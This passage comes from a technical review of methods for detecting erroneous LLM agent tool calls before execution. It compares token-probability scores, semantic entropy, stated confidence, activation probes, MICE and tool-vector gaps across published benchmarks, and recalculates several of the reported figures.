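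In a second version, the agent states its confidence as a number. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) prompts a customer-service agent to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence explanation to every action. This adds only a few tokens, works with closed models and produces a score before the tool runs. But the agent can also report high confidence in a hallucinated call, such as 0.95 for one with an invented order number.

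*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested a related task, answering questions about data in tables. Stated confidence and P(true) had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, while semantic entropy and simple agreement among five samples both reached about 0.75.

### The function-calling benchmark

Ye and colleagues at Oxford and Apple compared the three scores based on token uncertainty with semantic entropy and P(true) on requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. The 400 simplest requests come with one function and need one call, such as computing the area of a triangle. In three other sets of 200 requests each, the model must choose among several functions, make several calls (such as playing one artist for 20 minutes and another for 15), or do both.

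Another 240 requests cannot be answered with the function supplied, so the right response is to make no call. For example, one asks for the area of a triangle when the only function computes body mass index. The researchers kept only the cases in which a model called the function anyway, between 37 and 215 per model, and counted all of them as errors.

The eight open-weight models come from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families and have between 0.5 and 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote one call at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and the benchmark scored this call as right or wrong. Each model then generated ten more calls at temperature 1, where it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Excluding unparseable outputs removed less than 4% of answers for seven models but 17% for gemma-3-4b-it.

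The researchers also pooled the task sets, because a live system would probably apply one threshold to every kind of request. Pooling can bring the AUROC below that of every individual set, because if scores run higher on one kind of request than on another, correct calls of the first kind get higher scores than wrong calls of the second. For example, the average token uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.76 on the four answerable sets but only 0.71 when they were pooled.

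The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight models.

| Score | One tool, one call | Several tools, several calls | All answerable requests | Answerable and unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token uncertainty | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average token uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Sequence likelihood score | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
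| Semantic entropy, grouped by parsed call | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The sequence likelihood score did best in all four columns, but its lead over semantic entropy was small. On all answerable requests, the median difference across the eight models was 0.021 in its favour when semantic entropy used parsed calls, and a paired test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.31). Its advantage was significant only in the two pools that included unanswerable requests, where it was 0.061 and 0.040. Using ten generations therefore brought no clear benefit, although these results don't show that one generation is better than ten.

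The last row of the table uses the number of tokens alone as a score, to check whether the other scores merely reflect length. It has an AUROC of 0.61 on the pooled answerable requests, because requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and more errors. Length probably explains part of the sequence likelihood score's lead over the average on the pooled requests, since the average divides by length. Within individual task sets, where length is less informative about errors, the AUROCs of the two scores differ by at most 0.02.

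The AUROC of 0.76 also depends on the mix of errors in the benchmark. Some are undeclared arguments and wrong types, which schema validation would reject without any score. A developer who validates first needs to know how well the score detects the remaining errors, and the AUROC for those could be higher or lower. In a comparison discussed in a later section, token probabilities and sampling performed close to chance.

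### Why sampling adds so little

Models assign much higher probabilities to their tokens when they write function calls than when they write prose. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 on the function calls and 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of open questions. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups for the function calls and 6.4 for the questions.

The unwanted `year=1882` argument came from a three-part request about wars and economic events in France between 1800 and 1900, and the market value of two Rodin sculptures, *The Thinker* and *The Kiss*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote three calls and added the year to the last one. Nearly every token had a probability close to 1, and fewer than five had noticeably lower probabilities. One of these was `year`, where the error began. Another was an opening bracket and quotation mark, where the alternative was a different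 kind of quotation mark.

The second most probable token, `specific`, was much less probable than `year`. All ten answers that Ye and colleagues sampled had the same meaning and the same error, so grouping the calls by meaning showed no disagreement. The sequence likelihood score includes the slight uncertainty at `year`, but also the irrelevant uncertainty about the quotation mark. The tool's definition lists only a sculpture and an artist as parameters, so schema validation would have rejected this call too. But a model can also assign high probability to an invented order number and repeat it in every sample, and that call can pass validation.

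Repeated sampling can miss uncertainty that token probabilities show. Suppose a call contains one uncertain decision, where the model assigns 97% probability to a wrong value and 3% to the right one. The chance that ten samples all contain the wrong value is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The entropy is then zero, the same as for a call with no uncertainty, even though the token probability is still 0.97.

On this account, more samples or more randomness should help. With 30 samples, the chance that all agree falls to 40%. A temperature of 1.5 flattens the probabilities, lowering the 97% to 91% and the chance that ten samples all agree to 39%. In the benchmark, raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the AUROC of semantic entropy with parsed calls by 0.03 or 0.04 on the answerable sets, and drawing 30 samples increased it by 0.01 to 0.03. With either change, semantic entropy matched or slightly exceeded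 the sequence likelihood score on these sets. Temperatures of 2 and 3 mostly undid the gain, a temperature of 0.5 lowered the AUROC by up to 0.09, and 40 samples were no better than 30.

Semantic entropy remained 0.02 to 0.07 behind on the pools with unanswerable requests. It is also slower. Ye and colleagues took about 40 minutes to generate single answers for all models and requests, and three hours to generate ten samples of each.

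High token probabilities may not be the whole explanation, because scores based on a single answer sometimes do as well as repeated sampling in question answering too. Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions and found no statistically significant difference between their one-answer score and methods that need several answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang used only the entropy at the first meaningful token of an answer, which performed as well as or modestly better than agreement among ten samples on two sets of factual questions. The token probabilities of one answer may already contain much of the information that sampling provides, whatever the answer's format.

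### Scoring only the tokens that carry a decision

The doubtful quotation mark suggests an obvious improvement, which is to leave out tokens that cannot make a call wrong. Ye and colleagues keep only the tokens that decide:

- whether to make a call at all
- which function to call
- which arguments to include, and how many
- the value of each argument
- how many calls to make

A short set of rules sorts the tokens using only the model's output, not the reference answer. The rules drop tokens such as equals signs and the later parts of a function name, which follow almost automatically once the model has written the first part. In the refund call, they keep the digits of the order number and drop the equals sign before them. Each output format needs its own rules, and those for Ministral's JSON format keep 54% of the tokens.

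The average AUROC on all answerable requests rose from 0.76 to 0.78. But the median change across the eight models was 0.000, so a few models must account for most of the gain. The improvement was not significant on any task set. In an earlier abstract on Apple's website, Ye and colleagues say that selecting these tokens can improve single-answer scores. In the revised paper, they claim only that it improves calibration and may help slightly when the system declines its most uncertain calls.

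The calibration result is clearer. The researchers measured the gap between the confidence a score implies and the share of calls that are correct, smoothed over all confidence levels. For the sequence likelihood score, the gap fell from 0.147 to 0.091 on all answerable requests. For the highest token uncertainty, it fell from 0.075 to 0.053. That score is therefore the best calibrated, although it ranks calls less well.

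Rescaling P(true) without changing the ranking of the calls cannot fix its calibration, because accuracy does not rise steadily with P(true). Accuracy was about 75% for calls with a P(true) near 0.2, fell to 63% near 0.5, rose to 90% near 0.8 and then declined again. A developer who stops every call below 0.6 would therefore stop calls near 0.2 that are more accurate than those near 0.5.

### What declining uncertain calls achieves

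The previous section used the accuracy gains from declining 30% of requests to work out when declining is worthwhile. The same gains can be used to calculate how many wrong calls the policy catches and how many correct ones it stops. The last two columns below are calculated from rounded published accuracies, so they may be off by a few points. The score is the sequence likelihood score, computed only on decision-carrying tokens.

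| Requests | Accuracy on all | Accuracy after declining 30% | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, one call | just under 92% | 96% | 65% | 27% |
| Several tools, one call | 90% | 95% | 65% | 26% |
| One tool, several calls | 84% | 90% | 56% | 25% |
| Several tools, several calls | 79% | 86% | 53% | 24% |

Declining 30% of requests at random would catch 30% of the wrong calls and stop 30% of the correct ones. The score does considerably better, but a flag at this threshold only raises the odds of an error a little more than twofold. On the hardest set, almost half of the wrong calls still run. When the researchers added unanswerable requests, declining 30% raised accuracy from about 75% to 85% in one pool and from about 80% to 90% in the other.

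A stricter threshold does not eliminate errors. If the system runs only the 10% of calls with the lowest scores, those about which the models were most certain, accuracy reaches about 98% on the two sets that need one call, 95% when one tool needs several calls and 93% on the hardest set. The remaining error rates of 2% to 7% exceed the 1% threshold in the earlier payment example, so none of these groups would have been safe to run as a whole in that case.

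Ye and colleagues calculated what share of a perfect ranking's error reduction each score achieves when the system declines up to 30% of requests. The sequence likelihood score achieved 40%, semantic entropy with parsed calls 43%, and the sequence likelihood score on decision-carrying tokens 44%. Semantic entropy, which uses ten sampled answers instead of one, did slightly better than the plain sequence likelihood score despite its lower AUROC, because AUROC also counts the ranking among calls that no system would decline. The researchers did not test these small differences for significance.

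If token probabilities and repeated sampling fail on different calls, combining them could improve detection. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They sent each request two to five times, measured how much the calls differed, and trained a classifier on the differences, with or without statistics on token probabilities. When the classifier's estimate of uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the software replaces the call with "I don't know".

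The researchers score the result as (*C* − *I*)/*N*, where *C* is the number of correct calls, *I* the number of incorrect calls and *N* the total. A refusal counts as zero. An incorrect call lowers the score by as much as a correct call raises it, so the score suits an application that should stop calls with more than a 50% chance of error. The table gives results for the Llama model.

| Requests | No filter | Differences between calls | Differences and token probabilities |
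|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen (10,000 synthetic requests) | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.532 |
| Several tools, several calls | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.505 |
| One tool, one call (Python) | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 |
| No suitable tool | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 |

A filter raises this score by stopping more wrong calls than correct ones. On APIGen, the combined filter stopped about 19 more wrong calls than correct ones per 100 requests, compared with about 11 more for the filter without token probabilities. On the simplest requests, the filter without token probabilities was worse than no filter. Token probabilities helped most when no tool suited the request. Similarly, in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, the sequence likelihood score was significantly better than sampling on unanswerable requests.

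The results in the second and third rows of the table are probably optimistic, because they test the filter on the same functions and answers used to create the training data. These came from the Berkeley leaderboard, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote new questions for them. The APIGen and no-suitable-tool requests were new to the classifier, so they are better evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

### Closed models and constrained decoding

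Ye and colleagues tested small models, partly because the strongest closed models tend not to return token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this a serious obstacle for agents. The obstacle is not universal, since Villani and colleagues obtained token probabilities from four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1.

Repeated sampling works without token probabilities. When Ye and colleagues grouped parsed calls and counted the members of each group, the AUROC on all answerable requests was 0.74, the same as when they weighted groups by probability. The share of samples in the largest group also gave 0.74. For a closed model, a developer therefore loses only about 0.02 in AUROC compared with the sequence likelihood score, but has to pay for the extra generations. This figure may not hold for a much larger model, because larger models make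 fewer errors and may repeat the remaining ones more consistently.

Another problem is that constrained decoding can change the probabilities used to compute the score. Suppose the model has reached the first digit of the missing order number. It gives 60% to tokens that would leave the field empty or mark it as unknown, 8% to the digit 7 and 32% to the other digits. Without a constraint, the uncertainty of the 7 is −ln 0.08, or 2.5. If the schema allows only digits, the software removes the other tokens and scales up the digits' probabilities to total 100%. The 7 now has a probability of 20% and an uncertainty of 1.6. The score falls because the software removed the tokens that were evidence that the model had no number to give.

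In the extreme case, a schema permits only one value, and every token in it has a probability of 1, whatever the model would otherwise have written. But a constraint can also remove harmless uncertainty, such as over the choice of quotation mark, much as restricting the score to decision-carrying tokens does. The effect on a detector therefore depends on whether the service reports probabilities from before or after it removes the forbidden tokens, which a developer should check before setting a threshold. The benchmark by Ye and colleagues doesn't show how a schema affects detection, because its models could write unparseable output and so were not bound by one. A direct test would compute the score both ways for the same requests.

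One alternative is to measure uncertainty over actions instead of tokens. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) studies an agent that can call one of 16 tools or reply to the user, which makes 17 possible actions. It divides the probability that the model starts a tool call among the tools according to the probabilities of their names, then computes the entropy over all 17 actions. This score is at most ln 17, or about 2.8, and formatting does not affect it. Because replying is one of the actions, the score also reflects doubt about whether to call a tool at all. However, an agent that is certain of the wrong tool still scores close to zero, and the score does not cover arguments, so it would miss the invented order number.

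### Agents that take many turns

In the Berkeley tasks that Ye and colleagues used, each request is complete and comes with a list of tools. Agents often work over many turns, in which they question the user, look things up and act on the results. Ye and colleagues expected the sequence likelihood score to keep its advantage in such work, because that advantage comes from the format of the calls. They warned, however, that errors compound over turns and that using the score this way requires choosing how to combine the uncertainty of different turns.

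Oh and colleagues ran a pilot test on τ²-bench, in which an agent is given tools and a company policy, serves a simulated customer, and is graded on the final outcome. They averaged each score over the whole run and measured how well the average separated failed runs from successful ones.

| Agent and domain | Tasks solved | Token likelihood | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
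| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Most of these AUROCs are well below those for single requests, and in one domain Kimi-K2.5's token scores were slightly worse than guessing. The telecom results for Kimi-K2.5 are based on very few failures. Averaging token uncertainty over a run may partly explain the low AUROCs. In a run of 2,000 tokens, the invented order number in the refund example raises the average by less than 0.001.

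Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, ran a larger comparison on five models, using three domains from τ²-bench and the multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. They computed token scores only on the agent's actions, leaving out its reasoning, and tried several ways of combining the scores from different turns, which gave very different results. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the sequence probability of the first turn had an AUROC of 0.23, so higher confidence usually went with failure, while the average over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73. For gpt-4o-mini on the same tasks, the first turn did better, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.38 for the average. The samples are small and the margins of error wide, but no single way of combining turns worked for all models and domains.

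Sampling was often the strongest method in this study, even with only three extra runs per task. One of the better versions compares the sets of actions in two runs. If one run looks up an order and refunds it while another looks it up and cancels it, they share one of three distinct actions and score 0.33. Two runs that refund different orders would score 1, because the comparison ignores arguments. Another version has a separate model read both transcripts and judge whether they reached the same outcome, so it could in principle detect the different orders.

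Sampling probably performs better because complete runs have more opportunities to diverge. If each of 20 decisions has a 97% chance of coming out the same way, a second run matches the first throughout only 54% of the time. But this kind of sampling is hard to use as a check before execution, because the agent has to use its tools again for each extra run. That is acceptable in a simulation but not when one of the tools issues refunds.

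Self-assessment also did better than the single-request results suggest. Bouchard and Chauhan found it the strongest inexpensive method in most settings. They showed the model the transcript up to and including its final action and asked once whether the run had succeeded. Oh and colleagues instead averaged the confidence that agents stated at each turn. A model that can see the whole conversation may notice that nobody supplied an order number. A check at that point could still stop the refund if it is the agent's last action, but it would be too late to stop earlier harmful calls.

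Entropy also changes during a run, which is a problem for detectors that score calls one at a time. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) measured the entropy of tool-call decisions on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. At the first step, entropy was about 0.057 in runs that ended in a wrong answer and 0.029 in runs that ended in a correct one. But the correct runs averaged 0.063 over all their steps, so a threshold that flagged the typical failed run at its first step would also flag many later steps of successful runs.

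The pattern can reverse when the same model runs in a different harness, the program that prompts the model and runs its tools. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran Gemma-4-31B-IT on a set of questions with images, using several harnesses. With OpenCode, wrong answers tended to come from long runs with low entropy. With ZeroClaw, they tended to come from runs with higher entropy than the correct runs. A threshold tuned on ZeroClaw would therefore pass many of the wrong runs on OpenCode.

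## Tests of classifiers trained on internal activations

Token probabilities and repeated sampling both miss an invented order number if the model writes it with near certainty every time. A probe uses the model's internal activations, which may differ between an order number copied from the conversation and one the model made up. But a developer has to train the probe on labelled calls, so its value depends on whether it also works on tools, tasks and errors that were not in those calls.

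### How to build a probe

Healy and colleagues, who work at Amazon, started with a public dataset of conversations in which an assistant uses tools. They built five agents from it, for quick calculations, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping, and collected 2,411 calls per model. As described earlier, the model wrote its own calls in place of the recorded ones, and the researchers labelled any mismatch as hallucinated. They built the probe in three steps:

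1. Save the activations of the model's final layer as it writes each call.
2. Take the activations at the first token of the function name, the average over all the argument tokens, and the activations at the closing bracket. Join these three lists of numbers into one long list, **z**.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the label from **z**.

For the refund call, the first part of **z** comes from the start of `issue_refund`, the second from the order number and the reason, and the third from the final bracket. The activations at the function name cannot reflect the order number, because the model has not written it yet, but those at the final bracket can reflect the whole call.

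The network has two layers. The first computes 512 weighted sums of the numbers in **z** and replaces any negative result with zero. The second combines those 512 values into a probability of error:

*p* = σ(**w**₂ · max(0, **W**₁**z** + **b**₁) + *b*₂)

Training adjusts the weights so that *p* is high for hallucinated calls and low for correct ones. A separate set of validation calls is used to choose the threshold and calibrate the probabilities.

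The paper is inconsistent about the size of **z**. For Llama-3.1-8B, each list of activations has 4,096 numbers, so joining three lists should give 12,288, but the stated input size is 4,096. The paper has the same mismatch for the other two models. Either the researchers compressed the joined list, which the paper mentions as an option, or the results come from a simpler set of features.

The difference probably matters little. In a separate test on Qwen-7B, Healy and colleagues compared ten ways of combining activations, and all had AUROCs between 0.716 and 0.721. They conclude that averaging over the whole sequence works better than using a single token. But the average scored 0.721 and the last token alone scored 0.720, a difference too small to support that conclusion.

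### What the probe caught

The table gives results for the three models. The error shares, false-alarm rates and last column are calculated from the published counts and recalls.

| Model | Calls that were wrong | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Accuracy with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 53% | 86% | 3% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 61% | 71% | 18% | 73% | 57% |
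| Qwen-7B | 17% | 62% | 34% | 24% | 74% | 83% |

The paper's main comparison lists a recall of 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B. This is an average over correct and hallucinated calls, weighted by the number of each, although the paper describes it as performance on hallucinated calls. Recall averaged this way always equals accuracy. The probe recognised 97% of the correct calls and 53% of the hallucinated ones, so it missed about 276 of the model's 587 hallucinated calls.

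On GPT-OSS-20B, a flag from the classifier still raises the odds of an error about 18-fold, three times as much as a flag from the example detector with 60% recall and 10% false alarms. If only 2% of calls were wrong, precision would fall from 86% to about 26%, which would still be high enough to justify stopping a large payment.

A flag raises the odds that a call is wrong only a little more than threefold for Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.6-fold for Qwen-7B. On Qwen-7B, the probe flagged about 206 wrong calls and 400 correct ones, so two flags in three were false alarms. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the probe. But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and blocking the flagged calls would still reduce total harm if a wrong call does at least twice as much harm as a needless stop.

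Even these figures may be too favourable. Healy and colleagues describe using 60% of the calls for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which would leave about 480 test calls per model. But the results cover all 2,411 calls for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2,000 for Qwen-7B. If those results include calls the probe was trained on, it would probably do worse on new ones.

Healy and colleagues also tested two sampling baselines, which request each call three times and measure how well the answers agree. Their accuracy was about 95% for GPT-OSS-20B and 94% for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, with almost no false alarms. They caught 79% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong calls, 73% of Llama-3.1-8B's and about 45% of Qwen-7B's. The probe caught more errors than the baselines only on Qwen-7B, where it also stopped many correct calls. Healy and colleagues claim higher recall for the probe on all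 three models, but they compare the probe's average recall over both correct and wrong calls with the baselines' recall on wrong calls alone.

The baseline figures are also inconsistent with each other. If 43% of Llama-3.1-8B's calls were wrong and a baseline caught 73% of them with no false alarms, its accuracy would be about 88%, not the 93.5% in the paper. For Qwen-7B it would be about 91% instead of 94%. The baselines and the probe may therefore have been scored on different calls. The recalculated accuracies are still well above the probe's. The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs one generation instead of three.

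### Which layers and models work best

Healy and colleagues used only the final layer. Yeats and colleagues saved activations from every fifth layer of each model and trained a separate logistic regression for each layer. They used 750 Berkeley requests per model, 70% of them for training. They left out models that got 20% or more of their calls wrong.

Most of the remaining models had AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers, with the highest values in the middle to late layers. Using the final layer may therefore have put the Amazon probe at a disadvantage. But the software Yeats and colleagues used to generate the calls gave access only to the final layer, so they ran each finished call through a second program to record activations from the other layers. A live system that did the same would have to process every call twice.

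Probes worked better on larger models, with AUROCs about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The models' accuracy alone does not seem to explain this, since it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in AUROC among the nine smaller models. CoALM-70B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 got only about 85% of their calls right, yet their probes' AUROCs were about 0.08 higher than those for the smaller models. However, about a third of CoALM-70B's errors and half of Phi-4's were unreadable outputs, which may be easier for a probe to recognise.

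Training a model specifically for tool use seemed to make its errors harder to detect. Among the smaller models, AUROCs were about 0.05 lower for those trained this way. To test this more directly, Yeats and colleagues compared two models built on Llama 3.1. Probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 on the general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes-3, which had been trained for tool use.

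The mix of errors could explain much of that difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 47% of its calls wrong, and about four-fifths of those errors were values of the wrong type, compared with less than a third of Hermes-3's errors. Schema validation rejects wrong types without a probe, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well probes find the remaining errors in either model.

To catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes had to stop about 34% of correct calls from the largest models and 50% to 60% of those from the smaller ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 calls, 10% of which are wrong, using 55% for the smaller models.

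| | 70 billion parameters | About 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct calls stopped | 306 of 900 | 495 of 900 |
| Precision | 23% | 15% |
| Errors among calls that run | 1.7% | 2.4% |

Even with this many calls stopped, the error rate among those that run is above the 1% threshold for the $500 payment. The estimates are also uncertain, because only about 20 to 37 of the 225 calls in each test set were wrong.

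### Comparing the final call with earlier layers

A call can also be checked by looking at how it takes shape inside the model. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, propose a method called model-internal confidence estimation, or MICE. Their hypothesis is that a call deserves more trust if it forms gradually over the later layers than if it changes drastically in the last few. MICE works as follows:

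1. The model writes a call, picking the most probable token each time.
2. Software takes the activations of each earlier layer and applies the step that normally converts final-layer activations into scores for possible tokens. Picking the highest-scoring token at each position gives a provisional version of the call.
3. A separate language model measures how similar each provisional version is to the final call.
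4. A classifier uses these similarities and the joint probability of the call's tokens, leaving out formatting, to estimate the probability that the call is correct.

A model with 32 layers gives 31 similarities and one joint probability. When a user asked about the chance of rain in Sydney over the next five days, layers 5 and 15 of Llama 3 8B gave unrelated fragments of words and code. Layer 25 gave a jumble that included "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 31 gave nearly the finished call. The final layer gave the finished call to `forecast_weather`, with Sydney as the location and 5 as the number of days.

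MICE needs only one generation from the agent's model, but it requires more computation than a simple probe because the second model has to process all the provisional versions.

### Expected tool-calling utility

To evaluate MICE, Subramani and colleagues introduce a measure called expected tool-calling utility. A correct call earns 1 point if it runs, a wrong call loses *L* points if it runs, and a call that does not run scores zero. If *C* correct calls and *I* wrong calls run out of a total of *N*, the utility is

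(*C* − *L*·*I*)/*N*.

The application runs a call when its estimated probability of being correct exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). This is the earlier cost threshold with *B* equal to 1, because blocking a correct call forfeits 1 point. The paper uses three levels of risk:

- **Low:** *L* is 1/9, so a call runs if it has more than a 10% chance of being correct.
- **Medium:** *L* is 1, so the threshold is 50%. This gives the same score that Broecker and colleagues used for their filter.
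- **High:** *L* is 9, so the threshold is 90%.

The test used a synthetic dataset of requests for 50 tools, with 1,500 examples for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. In the table, "recalibrated" means the researchers grouped the training calls by joint probability and replaced each probability with the share of correct calls in its group. The MICE results are for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and was the better of two classifiers.

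| Model | Method | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Joint probability | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| | MICE, unseen tools | 0.349 | 0.011 | −0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Joint probability | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.229 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
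| | MICE, unseen tools | 0.233 | 0.051 | −0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Joint probability | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | Recalibrated | 0.229 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| | MICE, unseen tools | 0.232 | 0.021 | −0.068 |

At low risk, running almost every call is close to the best policy, so the methods barely differ. At high risk, an agent that relied on the plain joint probability would do worse than one that never ran a call. Many calls with a joint probability above 90% were wrong, so the score overstated the chance of being correct. Ye and colleagues found that the score understated this chance on the Berkeley requests, where the models were much more accurate, so a developer cannot assume the error always goes in one direction.

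Recalibration prevents these losses, but at high risk it does so by having the agent run few calls or none. MICE's utility was slightly above zero. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.024 over 750 calls, a net gain of 18 points, which an agent could get by running 27 correct calls and one wrong one.

A perfect detector would have scored far higher. If the recalibrated method ran every call at low risk, its score of 0.356 implies that Llama 3 8B got about 42% of its calls right. A perfect detector would run exactly those calls, for a utility of 0.42 at every level of risk. MICE achieved about a quarter of that at medium risk and 6% of it at high risk. By the same calculation, the other two models got about 31% of their calls right. All three models would then have made many mistakes, so these results may not apply to agents that make few.

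At medium risk, MICE beat recalibrated probabilities by a statistically significant margin for all three models, though for Llama 3 8B only against one of the two recalibration methods tested. At high risk, its advantage was significant for two of the three models. MICE and all the recalibrated methods had similarly small calibration errors, so the gain came from MICE being better at separating correct calls from wrong ones.

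The joint probability was about three times as important to MICE's random forest as any other feature. MICE's second classifier, a logistic regression, did about as well with the joint probability alone as with most combinations of features. But the random forest did worse without the similarities between layers, and those from the second half of the model helped more than those from the first half.

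The best method also depended on the number of labelled calls. Recalibrating the joint probability worked best with 150 or fewer, but with 300 the random forest beat the better recalibration method, even when that method used all 1,500 training calls.

### Scores available before the call is written

Some information about a likely mistake is available before the model names a tool. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, measure how close a request is to each of the available tools:

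1. For each tool, collect a few requests that should lead to it. Average the model's final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the tool name. The result is the tool's vector, **t**.
2. Record the activations **h** at the same position for a new request.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between **h** and each tool vector, **h**·**t**/(|**h**||**t**|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.
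4. Subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest.

Suppose a request has a similarity of 0.93 to `issue_refund` and 0.91 to `cancel_order`. The gap is 0.02, so the two tools match the request almost equally well. If the second similarity were 0.78, the gap would be 0.15, and the method would rate the choice of tool as safer.

Wu and colleagues also found that these vectors capture something that influences which tool the model calls. When they added the difference between two tool vectors to the model's activations, it named the second tool in 56% to 78% of pairs from a list of 15 tools, depending on the model. Without the change, it almost never did.

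In its abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that, for Gemma 3 12B and 27B, requests with the smallest gaps led to 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls as those with the largest. The later full text omits this figure, and its error analysis does not include the 27B model. It reports that errors were 2.9 to 15 times more concentrated among the quarter of calls with the smallest gaps, but describes these ratios as imprecise.

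The imprecision arises because Gemma 3 12B chose the wrong tool only 13 times in the later analysis. If only one of those errors fell in the quarter with the largest gaps, the quarter with the smallest gaps could contain at most 12 times as many. If none did, the ratio would be undefined.

AUROC uses all the calls, so it is a better summary. The table compares the gap with two scores based on token probabilities. The first-token margin compares the two most probable candidates for the first token of the tool name, and the full-name margin compares the probabilities of complete tool names.

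| Model | Wrong tools | Gap | First-token margin | Full-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap clearly beat the first-token margin on three models but did not differ significantly from the full-name margin on any. Its main advantage over the full-name margin is speed. It adds less than a tenth of a millisecond once the model has processed the prompt, while scoring every candidate's full name took 138 to 446 milliseconds.

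Holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have caught 75% of the wrong tool choices for Gemma 3 4B, 69% for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 43% for Qwen 3 4B. A few errors can change these figures substantially. For Gemma 3 4B, holding back 20% would have caught only 35%, and the increase to 75% comes from eight calls. Wu and colleagues therefore set no threshold.

The gap cannot detect wrong arguments, because the model has not written them yet. In the refund example, `issue_refund` fits the user's request, so the gap could be large even though the model is about to invent an order number. The AUROCs above measure only how well the gap detects wrong tool names. Wu and colleagues tried to change an argument from Tokyo to Paris by altering the activations at this position, but the argument stayed the same in all 30 trials.

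Similar tools are another difficulty. The vectors for `send_email` and `send_message` are nearly parallel, so a request for either will probably have a small gap even when the model chooses the right tool. In a test with ten similar tools, picking the tool with the closest vector was right 43% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A small text encoder that saw only the user's request picked the right tool 75% of the time.

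The text encoder's success suggests that the gap may partly measure how ambiguous a request is, rather than whether the model is about to make a mistake. More generally, Fomin, David and LeVi found in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* that some probes meant to predict harmful actions mainly reflect the model's situation rather than its next action.

A skipped tool leaves no call to score, so a detector needs information about the situation to catch it. A probe can estimate from the prompt whether the request requires a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a logistic regression for this on 900 examples, using activations from every layer before the model began its answer. On 2,250 new tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. If the probe indicates that a refund request needs a tool, but the model replies that the refund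 is on its way without calling one, the application could hold back the reply. The probe does not measure whether the model picks the right tool or arguments.

### Transfer to new errors, tools, tasks and models

A probe in a live system will encounter errors that its training data did not contain. Yeats and colleagues tested how well probes detect such errors by training them on some types of error and testing them on others. In one experiment, they split the errors into two groups. The first contained wrong values, missing arguments and unreadable outputs, and the second contained unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types. Training on either group and testing on the other gave AUROCs above 0.75 for many models. AUROCs were 0.05 to 0.10 higher for the larger models.

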